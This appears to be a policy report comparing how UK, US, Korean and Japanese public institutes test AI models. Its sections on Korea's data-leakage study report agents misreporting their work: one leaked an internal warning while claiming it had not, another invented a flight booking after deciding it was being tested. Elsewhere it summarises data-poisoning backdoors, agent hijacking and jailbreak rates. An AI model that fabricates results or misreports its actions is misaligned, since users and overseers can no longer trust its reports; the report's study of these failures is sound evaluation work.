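In October 2025 the two institutes and Anthropic published a study of data poisoning, in which an attacker hides malicious documents in the text that a model learns from. The study found that about 250 documents were enough, whether the model had 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) or 13 billion. Many researchers had assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed share of the text, which would be very difficult for a large model. The hidden trigger only made the models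 produce gibberish, and frontier models are much larger, so a more harmful attack on one of them might be more difficult. The collaboration worked well because Anthropic knew how to train the models and the public institutes had reason to publish a weakness that affects every developer.

Cooperation on measurement is looser. The AI Security Institute has developed its own statistical methods for judging how reliable a test is and software for deciding when a test has run long enough. NPL's scientists answer similar questions about radiation doses and clocks. The AI institute had good reason to start this work itself, because it needed specialists who understand language models. But a standing arrangement with NPL would give it a second opinion from people who have no stake in its results.

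The July reorganisation makes such an arrangement harder. AI policy moved to the Cabinet Office, digital services to the culture department, and science, presumably including NPL, to the business department. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, argues that the old department's strength was its ability to consider all these subjects together. She adds that such changes can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost working time. The AI Security Institute may gain from being nearer the prime minister, but it and NPL no longer share a minister who could tell them to work together.

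## What do the US standards institute and weapons laboratories add?

The United States put its AI testing center inside NIST, its national standards institute, so the people who test models there, unlike their British counterparts, work alongside measurement experts. The Department of Energy, not NIST, holds secret knowledge about nuclear weapons, and its staff and laboratories have helped an AI company recognise dangerous requests.

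### A center with a new purpose

The center started as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would stay within NIST and be industry's main government contact for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025). It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with a September 2026 order that federal agencies use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

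The US AI center dropped "safety" from its name but continued much of its testing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and looks for backdoors in foreign models. It also has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help ensure that the United States dominates international standards. Those last two tasks give it a reason to prefer results that make American models look good.

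In May 2026 the center signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

The center's work on methods most clearly reflects its place within NIST. In one report, as NIST summarises it, the center argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use in their analysis. Suppose an AI model answers 70 per cent of 200 questions correctly. If the evaluator cares only about those questions, repeating the test many times can remove almost all the uncertainty. If the questions stand for a much larger set of similar ones, the margin of error is about six percentage points, however often the evaluator repeats the test. Two honest testers could therefore report very different margins of error for the same score. The center has also drafted guidance on measuring uplift, the extra help a person gets from AI,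 and NIST is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027.

### Testing DeepSeek

In September 2025 the center compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4), according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Some were public. The center had built others privately with universities and federal agencies, which made them harder to game.

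The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber security, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. On average, one American model cost 35 per cent less to use than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. The testers tried to hijack AI agents by giving them malicious instructions that conflicted with the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to obey these instructions than agents built on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 per cent.

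Lutnick presented this as a national victory. He described the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

The numbers support a narrower conclusion. The cost result shows that a business could find one cheaper American model, not that American models are cheaper in general. The hijacking result is hard to interpret because it is given as a ratio, and "12 times more likely" could mean 12 per cent against 1 per cent or 60 per cent against 5 per cent. The jailbreaking result is clearer because it gives both rates. But a company that runs an open-weight model can add its own filters, so the rates for a model may not apply to every product built on it.

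The center also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. That is useful, but a buyer in India or Brazil might also want to know how often each model repeats misleading American narratives. Testing only for Chinese government propaganda makes the center less convincing as a neutral international evaluator, even if its measurements are correct.

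The center's later evaluations gave a clearer picture of the gap between American and Chinese models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Such an estimate can help officials plan because it suggests how long they have to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes available in a Chinese model.

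In July 2026 the center and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated attack against a company's network. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in cyber security, had reached step 11, and the leading American models had reached step 28.5. Later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the American lead was probably larger than the step counts suggest. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Britain's involvement makes the result easier for other countries to accept, because Britain has less interest in showing that American companies are ahead.

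### Closer to the White House

By November 2026 the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. A director appointed in April had lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was filling in.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been instructed to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

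Critics fear that political staff could change or hold back findings to please AI companies. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. It needs the money because its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's.

The center still publishes some work. Besides the draft on uplift, NIST lists advice on responding to incidents during AI training and testing, and a page on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on 14 August 2026. But all the models named in NIST's list since the 2025 change are Chinese, so Americans can learn more from their government about the weaknesses of DeepSeek than about those of the models most of them use.

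Britain's institute also moved closer to its head of government in 2026, but it kept publishing test results and admitted to an accident of its own. The loss of public reports therefore seems a bigger problem than the center's new reporting line.

### A classifier for nuclear weapons queries

An AI company can't easily judge by itself whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous. An answer may sound alarming but contain only what is already in textbooks, or seem dull but include the one technical detail a weapon-maker lacks. The people who can tell the difference work with classified information that they can't freely share with the company.

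In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for Sandia, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and it later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed the testing was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

After a year of tests, NNSA staff gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from an ordinary one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The staff wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it. Anthropic then used it to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories.

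Anthropic says exchanging information was harder than the engineering. The NNSA had to protect its secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could share real examples for testing the classifier. Instead, Anthropic used sample prompts from the NNSA to generate more, some dangerous and some harmless. It produced over 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process.

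The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were missed dangerous prompts, which made up 5.2 per cent of the dangerous prompts and 3.8 per cent of the total, so about 73 per cent of the prompts were dangerous. If there were 300 prompts in total, only about 80 were harmless. Labelling all 80 correctly is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4 per cent.

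That uncertainty matters because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are dangerous, and the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would catch about 95 of the dangerous ones but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, and staff would have to separate the real cases from the false ones.

Anthropic tried the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic, and it raised some false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

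This is good evidence that the classifier can recognise obvious requests, but weaker evidence that it would catch a patient expert who spreads a project over many innocent-looking questions. The NNSA supplied both the indicators used for the classifier and the examples used for the test, so failing to catch a kind of request missing from both would not have lowered the score. Anthropic also cannot easily measure how many dangerous conversations the classifier misses in real traffic, because nobody reviews most of the conversations it passes.

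Even with these limits, the project produced a tool that neither side could have built alone, and it used secret knowledge without publishing it. Anthropic said it would share its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that they could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. However, such classifiers can't protect open-weight models once people have downloaded them.

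The Department of Energy is also becoming a user of AI. Anthropic hopes to expand its work with the department so that Claude can help the laboratories' scientists do research faster. The laboratories should learn more about the model's faults by using it regularly, but the department could also become reluctant to publicise faults in a tool its scientists rely on.

### A confidential review before release

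The NNSA project depended on an agreement with one company. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order for a broader review that lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Developers can choose whether to take part (Newsday, 2026).

An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Trump put off signing it after industry objected, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. The objectors included David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser.

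A month is short for this sort of work, given that the NNSA spent a year red-teaming Claude before it shared its indicators. A one-month review can find serious dangers only if experts have already prepared the classified tests. This is a strong argument for permanent teams at the weapons laboratories. NIST's center can't do this work alone, because its mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations.

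The government kept the framework for the review confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. Keeping the test questions secret makes them harder to game and stops a hostile state from learning from them. Those reasons don't apply to the review's rules, such as which models qualify, who sees the results and what happens after a bad result. Without seeing those rules, outsiders can't tell whether the review has ever delayed a release.

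### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. The two-page accord has four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

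The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on some deadlines with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold its first board review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

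Mascellino reports that the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They have to be involved because they know their systems well, but they also have an interest in choosing rules they already meet. The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for minimum standards, so auditors may have to judge each company by its own rules. One company might require staff to review every action an AI agent takes on the internet, while another might require review of only one in a hundred. Both could pass their audits, although the second would miss far more problems.

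NIST could help here without becoming a regulator, since its center's mandate already includes helping industry develop voluntary standards. It could let outside scientists comment on a draft list of what an auditor must examine and how to report the results, then publish it as a common standard, as it has done with encryption.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, though the text leaves open making the measures law later. Companies still face some pressure because they publicly promised to meet a deadline. Journalists and investors can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be much harder for them to tell whether the auditor saw anything important.

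### A larger center at NIST

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, has published two plans for giving the government more technical capacity. The more direct one, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would expand the existing center. The expanded center would have 80 to 150 technical staff and a yearly budget of $67–155 million, after $155–275 million in set-up costs. At the top of the range, its yearly budget would be about twice the UK institute's.

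The enlarged center would test models for dangerous abilities and for behaviour such as deception, and it would fund research on controlling AI. Its director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the right to put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing. The center would also have a highly secure computing facility, cut off from the internet, because testers sometimes need a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and anyone who stole them could run the model.

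The plan would cost roughly $0.5–1.05 billion over five years, an average of $100–210 million a year, compared with the center's current $10 million a year. Even the upper five-year total is less than a fifth of what Sandia received in 2025. The money would fund independent assessments of several companies' models by the same methods, which companies have little reason to provide themselves.

The secure facility is harder to justify. The federation cites outside researchers who suggest it would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, so the difficulty is security. Others it cites think no existing data centre could protect the most powerful models from a determined foreign government. If the new facility were no more secure, spies could steal several companies' most valuable secrets from one place. The Department of Energy's laboratories already have classified computers, which the federation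 suggests borrowing at first. It would be sensible to find out how much testing the center can do on those before building its own.

Political exposure is a more serious objection. A director who briefs the president could get a warning heard quickly, but would also be easier to silence or dismiss, as the events of April 2026 suggest. The federation proposes that Congress authorise the center for five years and that Congress's auditors review it after three. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has a section on the center. A law could protect the center's existence and require it to publish, but couldn't easily make a president listen to its warnings.

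### A new research center at Commerce

The second plan, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, proposes a federally funded research and development center like Sandia, but sponsored by the Department of Commerce. An outside organization would operate the lab, so it could avoid federal pay limits and hire faster. Its scientists could publish and work on long-term problems, while NIST's existing center would oversee the lab and stay in charge of policy.

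The federation says a prototype with a few dozen researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It compares the size of the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research center at Carnegie Mellon University with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

The government already has many such centers, and several work on AI. The federation answers that the Software Engineering Institute serves the military, that Commerce's one existing center of this kind focuses on cyber security, and that laboratories such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley mainly use AI for scientific discovery. None has the job of evaluating frontier models in general. But NIST has set up AI centers with MITRE, the non-profit that runs Commerce's cyber security center. Commerce would need to show why it couldn't add model testing to an existing contract,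 which would probably be faster than setting up a new center.

Speed is important because a new center takes about 18 months to set up. If AI cyber skills keep growing at the UK institute's estimated rate, models will by then be able to complete tasks about 14 times as long as they can now. The prototype therefore looks like the better choice, since it could start with existing models and test methods and grow if it proved useful.

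A contractor would give the scientists some distance from politics, but Commerce would still control the money and the contract. That would be a problem under the proposed mission, because the center would not only evaluate models but also promote American AI exports, help to enforce export controls and support trade negotiations. A center that had to help sell American models abroad might hesitate to publish a serious fault in one of them. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict when it both promoted reactors and judged their safety. Commerce could avoid the conflict by leaving exports to its trade officials and having the center only test models and improve the tests.

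## What has Korea gained by placing AI safety in a national electronics institute?

Korea's AI Safety Institute opened inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), which already had engineers, a hiring system and close ties with industry. This probably helped Korea start testing AI models quickly. The arrangement also tied the testers to an organisation that develops AI and earns money by licensing technology to companies.

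### A helper for companies

In May 2024 Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit, where ten countries adopted a declaration on safe AI. Korea's AI safety institute opened six months later, on 27 November. Korea probably placed it in ETRI partly for speed, since a separate agency would have needed its own offices, payroll and management.

Kim Myung-joo, the institute's first director and a professor of information security, promised at the opening that it would support Korean AI companies and not act as a regulator. According to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches*, its job was to reduce risks that could hold those companies back in world markets. A week earlier, Kim had talked to European officials about how companies that follow Korea's AI laws might get exemptions from European rules.

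Twenty-four organisations, including the technology companies Naver, KT and Kakao and several leading universities, joined a consortium to work with the institute. Companies may be more willing to reveal their faults to an institute that helps them than to a regulator that could fine them. But the institute also has a reason to be lenient with companies whose cooperation it needs.

The Korea AI Safety Institute hires through ETRI's recruitment site. On its careers page, *AISI Career*, the institute asks for people who have tested language models or attacked their safeguards, and for people who know safety-critical software, nuclear systems or healthcare. ETRI also brings experience of writing technical standards, and it leads the work on a standard for testing AI.

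### What the institute has tested

The science ministry is funding the development of Korean foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products, and the institute has evaluated their safety. It also helped test AI systems before Kakao and the National Assembly, Korea's parliament, put them into use, Kim Myung-joo told ZDNet Korea (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *AI Safety Institute Head Kim Myung-joo: "AI Risks Are Only Beginning"*). Its staff look for dangerous abilities in cyber security and national security, and for AI agents that act on their own in harmful ways, according to Jung Hyun-jung's *AI Gets a 'Stress Test' Too* (2026), a report on a visit to the institute.

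The test for the National Assembly is a good example of public-interest work, because a parliament needs advice from someone who isn't selling it the system, though a commercial tester could also have given that advice. The director accepts that his institute can't do every test, since checking whether a model might help make dangerous chemicals takes different experts from checking whether it might addict teenagers. He wants specialist companies to do much of the testing, and the institute to help them reach an international standard.

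### Office work with secrets in it

The institute's most detailed published study is a joint test with Singapore's AI Safety Institute. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI agents leak sensitive information during ordinary work, when nobody is attacking them.

Each institute designed six scenarios. In one of Singapore's, an agent must arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that meeting include a private reminder to consider suing the other company, and the agent should send this reminder only to colleagues at its own company. In one of Korea's, the agent must pass a customer's request to two outside partners, each of which is allowed to see different details.

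Each institute ran all 12 scenarios ten times on each of three models, for 720 runs in total. At each step, the agent reasoned about what to do, used a tool such as email or a database, and read the result. A fourth model played the human user and graded the runs using a list of yes-or-no questions for each task. Some questions were about whether the agent had done the job correctly, and others were about whether it had protected the data.

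The two institutes agreed on the scenarios and questions but built their test systems separately. Korea used Inspect, the UK institute's free software, while Singapore wrote its own. The table shows how often an agent did everything correctly and safely, with the results for both sets of scenarios combined.

| Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 19.0 per cent (22 of 116) | 17.5 per cent (21 of 120) |
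| B (closed) | 47.8 per cent (55 of 115) | 33.3 per cent (40 of 120) |
| C (open-weight) | 21.4 per cent (24 of 112) | 22.5 per cent (27 of 120) |

Singapore left out 17 runs that reached a limit of 60 steps, but counting them as failures would change its figures by less than three percentage points.

These rates are low partly because a single mistake made a whole run fail. On individual questions, the agents met between 74 and 94 per cent of the requirements for correctness and between 80 and 100 per cent of those for safety. Still, a business that lets an agent email its customers has reason to care about even one mistake.

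An agent could do its job well and still reveal secrets. In Singapore's runs of a scenario where a pushy customer asked about a late delivery, Models A and C met every correctness requirement, but neither had a fully safe run. Another agent noted in its reasoning that it must not tell a customer about an internal risk warning. It then included the warning in its message and reported that it hadn't revealed it.

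On Singapore's scenarios, Model B was fully safe in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's. But it did the job fully correctly in 35 of Singapore's runs and only 21 of Korea's. Competence probably depends more than safety does on the software around the model, which would explain why the institutes' results differed mainly on competence.

Agreement had been much worse in the first round. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reported that the best model was fully correct and safe in 39 per cent of Singapore's runs and 8 per cent of Korea's. The institutes attributed the gap to differences in their test systems. The largest gap fell from 31 percentage points to about 15 in the second round, though the two rounds aren't strictly comparable because the second used different scenarios and a different set of models.

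Grading also improved. In the first round, people who checked a tenth of the runs disagreed with the AI judge on 18 per cent of the safety questions. In the second, they disagreed on about 5 per cent in Korea's runs and less than 1 per cent in Singapore's. Some hard cases remained, though. In one, an agent read only the titles of a set of software reports and so never saw the secrets inside them. The AI judge praised this as a protective measure, but the human checker said the agent's ability to protect secrets hadn't been tested.

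The two governments built the same test twice and learned how much a score can depend on the tester. A single laboratory could easily have missed this, and a company testing its own product would have little reason to build the same test twice.

### Why Korean results can differ from English ones

A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but help with the same request in Korean. One likely cause is that developers train models on far more English than Korean text, including the examples that teach a model what to refuse.

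In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), Korea's institute and eight other public bodies tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They gave the models prompts about crime, privacy and copyright, and also tried to get past their safeguards. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts, and people who knew each language checked the answers.

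The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English. The safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest, and only about half of at least one model's answers to the Korean jailbreak prompts were acceptable. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, one of them by about 14 per cent. The results come from a single run per language and few human checkers, so small differences between languages may mean little.

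The way testers score answers can also create a difference. The AI judge and the human checkers disagreed on 6.7 per cent of the Korean answers. Across all the languages, the judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful advice. Models answering in Korean also tend to avoid a flat refusal, which would seem impolite, so a judge that looks for a plain "no" could miss a polite refusal.

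Even the language of the judge's instructions can change its verdict. In *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean safety benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, the judge assessed an answer that explained how to manipulate photographs. It rated the answer unsafe when instructed in English but safe when instructed in Korean. Human reviewers found that the judge oversimplified when it worked in Korean. The benchmark's developers therefore chose English instructions, while admitting that the judge would miss some nuances of the Korean prompts.

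The gap seems to have closed for some of the best models. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compared 14 models on English prompts and on a larger set in four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the other 12 scored an average of 0.03 lower on the larger set than on the English prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53, while two DeepSeek models scored slightly higher on the larger set. A perfect score may also mean that the questions have become too easy to reveal any remaining weakness.

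Testers also can't estimate a Korean score by subtracting a fixed amount from the English one. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which tested open models in 59 languages, found that English results didn't predict results in other languages. Adapting harmful prompts to local cultures made most of the leading models less likely to comply, but made two others more likely to.

Korean tests are therefore probably most useful for the cheaper and open-weight models that many businesses run. They can also cover risks that a translated American test would miss. For example, one of Korea's agent scenarios checks whether the agent reveals a customer's resident registration number, which identifies a person in Korean official records.

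### From a list of names to published results

For its first year and a half, the institute published very little of what it found. In May 2026 it listed 42 Korean and foreign models it had tested since January 2025, but gave only their names and the kinds of test. According to Lee Na-yeon's *AI Safety Institute Moves Towards Publishing Model Report Cards* (2026), the main exception was Kakao's model Kanana, which the institute had tested with Korea's telecoms standards association. Some people had begun to question what the institute was doing.

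In June the institute put the full report of the second Singapore study on its website and said it would gradually publish more. The director promised to release as much of future evaluations as possible unless the company concerned refused, and said some models might remain anonymous.

ZDNet Korea described this as effectively the first time the institute had released detailed figures. But some of Korea's results were already public because it had worked with a more open partner, Singapore's institute, which published Korea's figures from the first round on its website in January.

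People in the industry suspected that the institute withheld its results because they would show how far Korean models, including those in the ministry's programme, lagged behind American ones. Nobody has proved this, and the institute may have been cautious for ordinary reasons, such as tests that weren't yet reliable. The first round with Singapore shows how misleading an early score could be.

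The new policy still lets companies hide bad results. Suppose the institute tests ten models, four do badly, and the developers of those four refuse publication. Readers would see six good results and might conclude that Korean AI was safe. The institute could avoid this by at least publishing how many companies refused.

The Singapore study doesn't name the models it used. Other testers can still learn from it, but a hospital choosing an agent to handle patients' records can't tell which one was the safest.

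### Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

The institute signed an agreement with OpenAI on 17 June 2026 at ETRI's Seoul office. The two will share methods for testing high-risk uses of AI and information about testing models in Korean, according to *OpenAI Strengthens Cooperation with Korea on Safety* (Park Jong-jin, 2026). They also plan to run joint evaluations with Korean test questions that the institute has written. OpenAI already had similar agreements with the institute's counterparts in the United States, Britain and Japan.

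The agreement might also help with Korea's AI law. Some of the law's duties apply only to models whose training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. No model fell under those duties in June, but the government will need developers' help to find out when one does, because outsiders can't easily measure how much computing a company used.

Anthropic signed an agreement with the science ministry the next day. Park Jong-jin's *Science Ministry and Anthropic Sign Agreement on AI Safety and Cyber Security* (2026) reports that the two sides will study how AI affects cyber attack and defence, assess the risk of misuse in Korean, and red-team AI agents. The institute is to work with Anthropic on the safety evaluations. Google DeepMind had signed an agreement with the ministry in April.

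Korea can offer these companies good test questions in Korean and people who can judge the answers, both of which are scarce outside the country. But the agreements didn't settle whether the institute can test new models before their release. Five months later, its director said that access to models was still a problem to solve, through diplomacy as well as law.

### A sealed test facility and a public portal

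In November 2026 Kim Myung-joo said he had asked the government for a test facility, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies could share. The institute would supply the computers and testing tools. An agent that misbehaved during a test there couldn't damage anyone else's systems. Agents did cause such damage in July, when the UK institute tested them with open internet access.

The facility would also help small companies that can't afford such equipment. It would be less useful for testing foreign models, because many of the most capable ones run only on their developers' computers. In the Singapore study, the institutes accessed all three models over the internet. To test a closed American model in a sealed facility, the institute would have to persuade its developer to bring a copy to Korea.

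Isolation also makes a test less realistic. Korea's side of the Singapore study used a real workspace on Slack, an office messaging service, partly because a copy would have been hard to build. In another scenario, a flight-booking site failed to open, and one agent concluded that it was in a test and invented the booking. A sealed facility would need convincing imitations of the outside world to avoid this.

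The second plan is a website where the public can report harm from AI, which could open as early as the beginning of 2027. The institute would give people information or pass their reports to the responsible authority. Kim reasons that an agent can hurt people who have never used AI. He gave the example of students cheating with AI glasses in Korea's university entrance exam, where honest candidates who had never used the technology would lose places.

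The ministry and the institute have already recruited 80 volunteers to report errors and dangers. The institute checks their reports, uses them in its research and shares them with the companies involved. Each AI company hears mostly from its own users, so a public body is better placed to notice the same fault in several companies' products. But people can report only the harm they notice, and the victim of a data leak may never hear about it. So Kim also wants agents to record their instructions and actions, and a procedure for getting information from abroad when a foreign system harms people in Korea.

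Decisions about releases would still rest with companies and the government, he said, with the institute supplying the evidence.

### The end of project-based funding

The institute's host is changing how it pays for research because the government is ending the project-based system, which made researchers win contracts to cover much of their pay. Electronic Times' *The Power of Basic Research Behind Strategic Research* (2026) explains that as each government contract expires, the money becomes core funding for "strategic research projects", which government research institutes lead themselves to serve national missions.

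ETRI shows what was wrong with the old system. Its roughly 1,900 researchers ran about 600 projects a year, or one for every three researchers, worth an average of one billion won each. ETRI's president said that researchers spent only 37 per cent of their working time on research and the rest on proposals, reports and other administration. He told reporters that critics had compared them to salesmen trying to make a living (Ahn Se-jun, 2026, *ETRI President: "Less Research with Poor Prospects, More Focus on Physical AI"*).

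Strategic projects now make up 40 per cent of ETRI's research, according to Kim Young-jun's *Strategic Research Reaches 40 Per Cent* (2026). Seven weeks earlier, Herald Economy's *ETRI President to Move 90 Per Cent of R&D to Missions* (2026) put mission research at 22 per cent, with a target of 90 per cent by 2030. The two figures may cover different years or parts of the budget. Both reports describe a large move away from contracts, which ETRI's president wants to bring below 10 per cent by 2030.

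A strategic project could help safety work by funding repeats of the same test on new models for several years. It could also let engineers build better test systems without stopping to write the next proposal.

But the reform doesn't guarantee any money for safety. The institutes plan strategic projects around the needs of ministries and industry, which may not want tests that could embarrass them. *Follow-Up to the End of PBS Becomes an Issue for Parliament's Audit* (Song Yoon-seop, 2026) reports that the National Assembly's research service has also questioned whether the body that coordinates these projects is strong enough. If coordination is weak, several institutes could work on the same popular subject while nobody pays for routine testing.

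### Does ETRI have divided interests?

The first of ETRI's six new roles is to develop Korea's own AI and technology to make AI safe, and it also covers data centres and AI chips. The role is meant to secure national "technological sovereignty" in AI, according to Kim Young-jun's *ETRI Redefines Its Roles Around AI and Next-Generation Communications* (2026). ETRI's president also wants to raise the institute's licensing income from about 60 billion won a year to more than 100 billion.

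Because the institute combines these jobs, a tester who finds a fault can ask a colleague there how to fix it. Its safety methods are also more likely to reach Korean companies, since it already supplies them with technology.

But the licensing target gives ETRI a growing financial interest in the companies that use its inventions. If the AI Safety Institute found a serious fault in a product built on ETRI technology, publishing the finding could cost its host money. The reform frees ETRI's researchers from chasing government contracts, but the target could make them depend more on pleasing industry.

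The science ministry's interests are probably a bigger problem. It oversees ETRI, runs the foundation model programme and has the institute evaluate the programme's models, so a bad result would embarrass the ministry as well as a company. Moving the institute out of ETRI would help little if the ministry still controlled it.

No public evidence shows that ETRI or the ministry has changed or suppressed a safety result. The long silence about test scores is concerning, but ordinary caution would explain it just as well. The joint work with Singapore is better evidence of independence, because the Korean testers published results that differed from their partner's and helped explain why.

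That work also suggests a safeguard for when the institute tests a model from the national programme or one that uses ETRI's technology. It could ask a foreign institute to run the same test and agree beforehand that both will publish their results. The ministry would then find it much harder to hide a bad result, and Korea could still benefit from ETRI's engineers.

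## How does Japan share the work between an industrial research institute and a safety institute?

Japan keeps its AI safety institute separate from its industrial research institute, unlike Korea, which put its AI testers inside an engineering institute. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) develops methods that companies can use to build safer AI products. The Japan AI Safety Institute coordinates ministries, publishes guides and has recently begun to test models itself. So far this arrangement has helped manufacturers who put AI into products more than officials worried about frontier models.

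### A small office with many partners

The government set up the safety institute in February 2024 and placed its secretariat in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that works on software and cyber security. The Cabinet Office and other ministries set policy, and the institute works out how to evaluate AI and what guidance companies need. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists five partner research bodies, including AIST, and 12 ministries and agencies besides the Cabinet Office.

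The safety institute had about 30 staff in March 2026, some of them part-time. It counted about 60 at the American center and about 200 at the British institute. Japan's national AI plan of December 2025 called for roughly doubling the staff immediately, but the institute says limits on public pay make it hard to recruit AI experts. It also says it is a virtual organisation whose partners' different rules for handling information slow its work. Those differences would matter even more in tests of dangerous abilities, where partners would have to share secrets.

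The division of work is clearest in robotics. AIST leads the safety institute's robotics group, whose members include Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Hitachi and Panasonic, according to *JAI-Trust: Work in Robotics* (Nakabo, 2026). The safety institute's list of publications includes a guide to evaluating AI in robots, published in July 2026. AIST's engineers know how robots injure people, and the safety institute can issue guidance that every ministry recognises.

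### AIST's quality guideline

AIST began studying the quality of AI in about 2015. In 2018 it formed a committee with more than ten Japanese companies, which has met almost every week since, according to Yutaka Oiwa (2026), who is responsible for AI safety at AIST. AIST published the committee's main product, the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, in June 2020 and its fourth Japanese edition in December 2023.

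The guideline deals with a problem that older quality methods weren't designed for. Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, and an inspector can read them. A machine learning system gets its rules from examples, so a fault may come from a gap in the data that nobody can see in the code.

The second English edition (2022) therefore separates external quality, which is what the user gets, from internal quality, which is what the developer can control. It names three external qualities (safety, performance and fairness) and nine internal properties of the data, the model and the software around them.

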